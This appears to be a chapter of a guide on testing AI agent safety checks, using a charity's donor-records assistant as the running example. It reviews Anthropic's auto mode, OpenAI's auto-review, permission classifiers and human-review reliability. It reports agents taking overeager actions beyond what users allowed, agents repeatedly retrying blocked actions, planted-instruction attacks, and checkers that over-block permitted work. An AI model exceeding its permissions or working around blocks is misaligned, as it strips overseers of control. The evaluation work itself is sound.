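The 2024 paper had no experiments. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a first version in a small simulated world. Separate neural networks learned to deliver packages, to rescue people and to predict which action would push someone off the bridge. The shield blocked an action when the prediction network's estimate exceeded 0.8. After 100 episodes of feedback, the robot had learned both rules and the judge's ranking. It waited when someone was on the bridge,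 and in the test dilemma it put the rescue first.

This shield doesn't look ahead because the network learned from single steps. The robot may walk right up to a person as long as its next move doesn't push them. The shield also assumes that at most one action in any state could push someone. The simulation supplied the morally relevant facts without error, and the judge was a program with fixed rules. The test therefore shows that the parts work together, but not how the robot would act if the classifier overlooked a drowning person.

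A more basic problem is that the ranking ignores probabilities and amounts. Putting the rescue first is easier to defend if nobody can estimate how long the swimmer will last or how likely a collision is to push the other person in, which Dargasz explicitly assumes for the test. With better information, a small chance of rescuing the swimmer might not justify almost certainly pushing the other person in.

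A single correction can also affect too many cases. Suppose the assistant follows a rule about privacy, and a trustee tells it that it should have kept one family's records out of loyalty. The assistant would now rank loyalty above privacy whenever the two rules conflict, including in cases where the trustee would have chosen differently. The rules would be more useful to the charity for explaining a question to the manager. If two duties conflict and neither is ranked above the other, the assistant should ask before taking an irreversible action instead of choosing at random.

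### When no permitted action is left

A strict limit can rule out every action available to the agent. In the experiment by Bengio and colleagues, the episode ended when the check rejected every action. That is harmless in a simulation, but if an assistant stops halfway through moving the charity to a new donations system, the charity is left with an unfinished move.

The fixed shields of 2017 avoid this trap by never letting the agent enter a state without a safe way forward. This guarantee depends on the model being correct. Alshiekh and colleagues count any event that the model ruled out as a win for the agent, since the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. After such an event, the shield treats every action as safe and stops blocking anything. An operator should instead treat such an event as a reason to pause and alert someone.

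The probabilistic shield of Jansen and colleagues can always fall back on the least risky action. Suppose continuing the move to the new system has a 6% chance of losing regular payments, stopping has a 30% chance, and the limit is 5%. Both exceed the limit, but continuing is clearly better. The assistant should continue, tell the manager that it has gone over the limit, and recalculate the risks after each further step. It shouldn't raise the limit to 6% for the rest of the job, because that would also permit new, avoidable risks.

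The charity can prevent some of these situations by running the calculation before the work starts. If even the safest way to complete the move has a 6% risk, the assistant should ask the manager while the old system is still running and can safely be left alone.

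## Testing the whole decision rule before relying on it

The charity's assistant now has a classifier, a score for how bad each outcome would be, a locked archive and a manager it can ask. Testing the classifier alone won't show whether these parts work together. If the classifier flags 90% of wrongful deletions but the manager approves half of the flagged ones, the rule stops only 45%. If the assistant abandons the whole clear-out at the first flag, it avoids harm but gets no useful work done. The charity has to run the complete rule on realistic tasks and record the harm done, the useful work lost and the interruptions.

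### Counting by task

Wrong blocks add up over a long task, just as small risks of harm do. If a checker wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a task with 100 checked actions has a 33% chance of at least one wrong block. An agent that has to stop when blocked would then fail about a third of tasks of this length, while one that can find another way to do the task would lose only a few seconds.

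*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) counts lost work this way for classifiers that decide which permissions an agent gets for a task. RoBERTa-large, a small trained model, withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku, a general language model given a few examples, did so in 11%, but it also granted more unnecessary permissions. Haiku was the better choice only if more than 84% of tasks had to run without help, which RoBERTa-large couldn't achieve.

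Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured harm and lost work together. They used 682 programming tasks in which a legitimate request could lead to a specific harm, such as deleted data or a leaked password. These are some of the results:

| Check on the agent's commands | Tasks harmed | Completed safely | Declined or paused before any harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 9.1% |
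| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 44.7% | 16.9% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 18.3% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 19.1% |

Caper, the researchers' own system, runs each command in a sealed-off copy of the workspace, gives a language model a short report of the effects, and undoes the command if the model rejects it.

With auto mode, 4.9 fewer tasks in every 100 were harmed than with no check, but 18.3 more were left unfinished without harm. On these figures, auto mode is worth using if a harmed task is more than 3.7 times as bad as an unfinished one. For TS-Guard, the threshold is about 15 times. The charity scores a harmed task at 100 and an unfinished one at 5, a ratio of 20, so either check is worth using there. An operator whose tasks risk milder harms might do better with no check.

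The comparison between auto mode and no check is rough because auto mode ran inside Claude Code, while the unchecked agent ran in simpler software. The researchers also used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as auto mode's classifier. When they ran Caper inside Claude Code with the same models, harm was 10.0%, which is the fairer comparison with auto mode's 14.8%.

Wu and colleagues also built a second benchmark in which every dangerous task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but no harmful result. A checker that judges only the wording can't tell a dangerous task from its safe twin. Caper's language model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins without the report of effects and 1.0% with it. With the report, it still blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks.

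The charity could use this design by writing the donor request twice, once with a retention policy that permits deletion and once with a policy that forbids it. If the assistant does the same thing both times, it isn't using the policy.

### Anthropic's auto mode

Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026 as a middle ground between approving every action by hand and running without approvals. Fixed rules let through actions the company considers low-risk, such as reading files. A classifier checks the rest in two steps. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier gets the same material again and is instructed to reason carefully. The software blocks the action only if both steps flag it.

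The second step can therefore remove false alarms, but it can't catch anything the filter missed. Anthropic tested both versions:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one in which the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user allowed.

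The reasoning step cleared about 95% of the false alarms but also let through about one in nine of the overeager actions that the filter had caught. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 10,000 actions the second step adds about one miss and removes about 810 false alarms. It is worth using unless a miss is nearly 800 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss won't be that bad for routine commands, but it easily could be when the action is erasing a company's main database, so a designer might keep the filter's verdict there and skip the second step. Anthropic has since moved partly in this direction, and the classifier should now never approve sending code or secrets outside the organisation.

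In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of something similar as permission. The same mistake would occur at the charity if a manager approved deleting duplicates on Monday and an assistant took this as permission to delete lapsed donors on Tuesday.

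This is hard to fix by changing what the classifier receives. A version that received only the agent's tool calls, without the user's messages, missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Adding the agent's explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic also tried rewording the prompt and found no change that helped more than it hurt.

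Consent therefore needs its own test. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) presents each operation in four versions with different permissions. It counts a scenario as correct only if the guard gets all four versions right, so a guard can't do well by always refusing or always agreeing. A language model that reviewed the cases directly got all four right in 22 of 40 scenarios, and a method called schema review did so in 34.

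When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. Anthropic calls this "deny-and-continue". As a backstop, auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, the software ends the process instead.

If false alarms were independent, the probability of three wrong blocks in a row would be 0.004³, or about 1 in 16 million. So a handover usually means that the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't, or that the classifier is wrong about the whole task, and a person should look in either case. Even with the limit, at least one of three independent dangerous attempts would get through 43% of the time.

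### How much 52 cases can show

A miss rate of 17% in 52 cases is about nine misses. The usual 95% interval, which assumes results follow a bell curve, runs from 7% to 28%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that this method usually gives intervals that are too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred cases. The Wilson interval, which is better for small samples, gives a range of roughly 9% to 30% for the true miss rate.

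The interval also accounts only for random sampling error. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier may also be more likely to miss.

The false-alarm rate is much more precise, since 0.4% of 10,000 is 40 cases, which gives an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. But it comes from Anthropic employees, whose work may not resemble a charity's.

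As with TS-Guard's flags, most of auto mode's blocks will be wrong if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 checked actions, auto mode blocks 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 17% of its blocks are correct. (This matches the miss rate by coincidence.) Varying the miss rate across its whole interval changes that share only from 15% to 19%. The base rate has a much larger effect, since the share is 2% if 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous and 68% if 1 in 100 is.

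This means the charity shouldn't treat every block in the log as an attempt to do wrong. It isn't a reason to switch the checker off, because a mistaken block usually leads only to a retry.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests for managing software and servers. In each, the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the extent or the risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's permission (interval 73.8% to 87.4%). This was partly because fixed rules let through 93 of the 253 actions without sending them to the classifier. On the other 160, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions and wrongly flagged 31.9% of the authorised ones.

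Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% because they tested a different workload. That seems right, but "clear out the old donor records" is much more like their requests than like ordinary coding work. Until the charity has its own results, it should plan for a miss rate closer to theirs. The test dates from April 2026 and Anthropic has changed the classifier since, so the current rate may be lower.

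### Newer figures for auto mode

In August, Anthropic published several new test results, including one in which auto mode blocked 89% of planted commands. For another test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it protects. Apollo then retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks in the retest, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because Anthropic hadn't seen these attacks, the result is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond the known ones. Anthropic points out that the result doesn't estimate the miss rate in ordinary use.

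Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is closer to what an operator wants to know, since it measures harm per session under the complete rule. But users chose their own mode, a language model graded the harm, and both percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual approval sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer, auto mode would have the higher rate of serious harm overall. Anthropic's article doesn't give the flagging rates.

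### OpenAI's auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can edit a project's files and run local commands but can't use the network. It must ask permission to do anything outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, released in April, in which a second agent answers these requests in place of the user. The second agent considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effects. OpenAI gave the job to a separate agent because the first one is under pressure to finish its task and may treat the sandbox as an obstacle.

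In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

In a larger sample, the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. This figure measures convenience, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. To measure safety, OpenAI used invented cases, and the reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager ones. Auto-review's 9.7% miss rate can't be directly compared with auto mode's 17%, because Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions. On invented data leaks, auto mode missed only 5.7%.

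OpenAI's results also depend on which cases are tested. Auto-review denied 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions when the test covered running untrusted code, exposing secrets and uploading data. When the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, it denied 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the additional misses to cases that weren't very serious, and researchers often agreed with the reviewer. A charity worried about deletions should still ask for the figure for deletions alone.

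We can't tell from the snapshot how many dangerous actions got through. If ten of the 10,000 actions had been dangerous and all ten had reached the reviewer, it should have denied about nine. It denied seven, and some of those may have been harmless. Dangerous actions may have been rarer, some may have happened inside the sandbox, or the reviewer may catch a smaller share of real cases than of invented ones. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review doesn't guarantee security and isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims.

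Anthropic's August article includes a newer test of both products, which it commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers tried 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex 5.83% of the time with auto-review and 19.03% without it. None succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so the checker had almost no attacks left to stop. OpenAI had also released a new version of auto-review by the time the results came out.

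Zero successes in 720 attempts show that the rate is below about 0.4% only if the attempts are independent. If repeating a scenario always gave the same result, there would be only 72 independent cases, and the rate could be as high as 4%.

### Testing the person as well

Both products send some decisions to a person, so their safety depends partly on what that person does. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, present a method, called READY, that tests the agent and the reviewer as one system:

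reliability = share the agent decides × agent's success rate on that share + share sent to a person × person's success rate on that share

One example uses 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan. An agent investigates each question and states its confidence in its answer. If the confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a clinician.

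GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76% with a safety margin, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. With Sonnet 5, the agent decided 70.4% of cases and got about 84% of them right, which gives

0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90 ≈ 86%

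The 0.90 human success rate is an assumption, since no clinicians reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues therefore calculate the lowest human success rate at which each system would still qualify. It is 67.7% for Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna. If clinicians got 75% right, only Sonnet 5 of these three would qualify. A reviewer's success rate on ordinary cases might overstate how well they would do here, because the agent sends them the hard ones.

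READY also guards against choosing a threshold that meets the target only by chance. The researchers chose each threshold on 375 cases, froze it, and tested it on the other 375. A system qualified only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability reached the target. Only 46% of the chosen thresholds passed without a safety margin, compared with 95% when the researchers aimed five points above the target. GLM-5.2 failed even with the margin because the lower end of its interval was 72.5%, although its estimated reliability was 76.2%.

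In this example, the agent finishes before anyone decides whether to review its work, so saved runs are enough to compare many thresholds. Testing a rule that interrupts the agent requires live runs of each version of the rule on a copy of the database.

### A test plan for the charity

The charity should write down what counts as passing before it sees any results. For example, the agent might pass if it makes a wrongful deletion in at most 1% of tasks, completes at least 80% of permitted tasks, and asks no more than ten questions a day.

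The charity can begin by testing the rule on held-out cases. Staff collect past requests, add similar requests that are safe to carry out, and split the set in half. They use one half to set the thresholds, freeze them, and then run the complete rule on the other half, including the archive, the retries and the manager's answers. To show with 95% confidence that the rule misses fewer than 10% of wrongful deletions, the charity needs 29 wrongful cases with no misses, or 46 with one miss. Five runs of the same case count as one case. The charity should also compare the rule with simple alternatives, such as archiving everything or always asking. If the rule fails and somebody adjusts it, staff need new cases for the next test.

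The charity should next test the decision rule on **shifted cases**: a new database format, vaguer requests, records from another charity, and a manager who has already answered 50 questions. It should report the results for each group separately.

In a **silent trial**, the rule runs alongside real work and records what it would have done, while staff still make every decision. This gives good estimates of false alarms and interruptions. It doesn't estimate misses well, even if staff label the actions the rule would have allowed, because at a rate of 1 in 1,000, 3,000 actions would include only about three dangerous ones. The rule also doesn't block anything during the trial, so a silent trial doesn't replace the live runs on a copy.

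**Limited use** should start with one kind of action that staff can undo, such as archiving. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that evidence counts only for the kind of action tested, so hundreds of successful restarts of a program don't show that an agent can safely replace its passwords. Similarly, a thousand good archiving decisions wouldn't justify letting the assistant delete things. The charity should count rejected and abandoned proposals as well as completed ones, and track how often staff reverse an action. If approvals and reversals both rise, the manager is probably reading proposals less carefully, and the assistant shouldn't get more freedom.

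Auto mode expanded in stages too. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced it as a research preview on a single subscription plan. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The charity also needs rules for when to stop the system. *R-BED* (2026) proposes defaults for systems already in use. After serious harm, the system stops until someone has reviewed the incident, and repeated near misses require a repair. Having more alerts than the reviewers can handle is itself a problem, because unread alerts don't help anyone monitor the system. For serious risks, someone outside the team that made a repair has to verify it, and every failure must lead to a change in the tests.

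How the charity should recalibrate depends on what has changed, and Chatrath and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the charity changes only its target or a cost, it can recalculate the thresholds from saved results, provided the new rule wouldn't have altered what the assistant did. If it changes the definition of a wrongful deletion, it can relabel the old runs, as long as they contain the facts the new definition needs. If it changes the assistant, the tools or the kind of work, it has to run the tests again. A new retention policy changes the definition and probably the assistant's behaviour, so the charity should test the assistant on held-out cases again before letting it delete anything under that policy.
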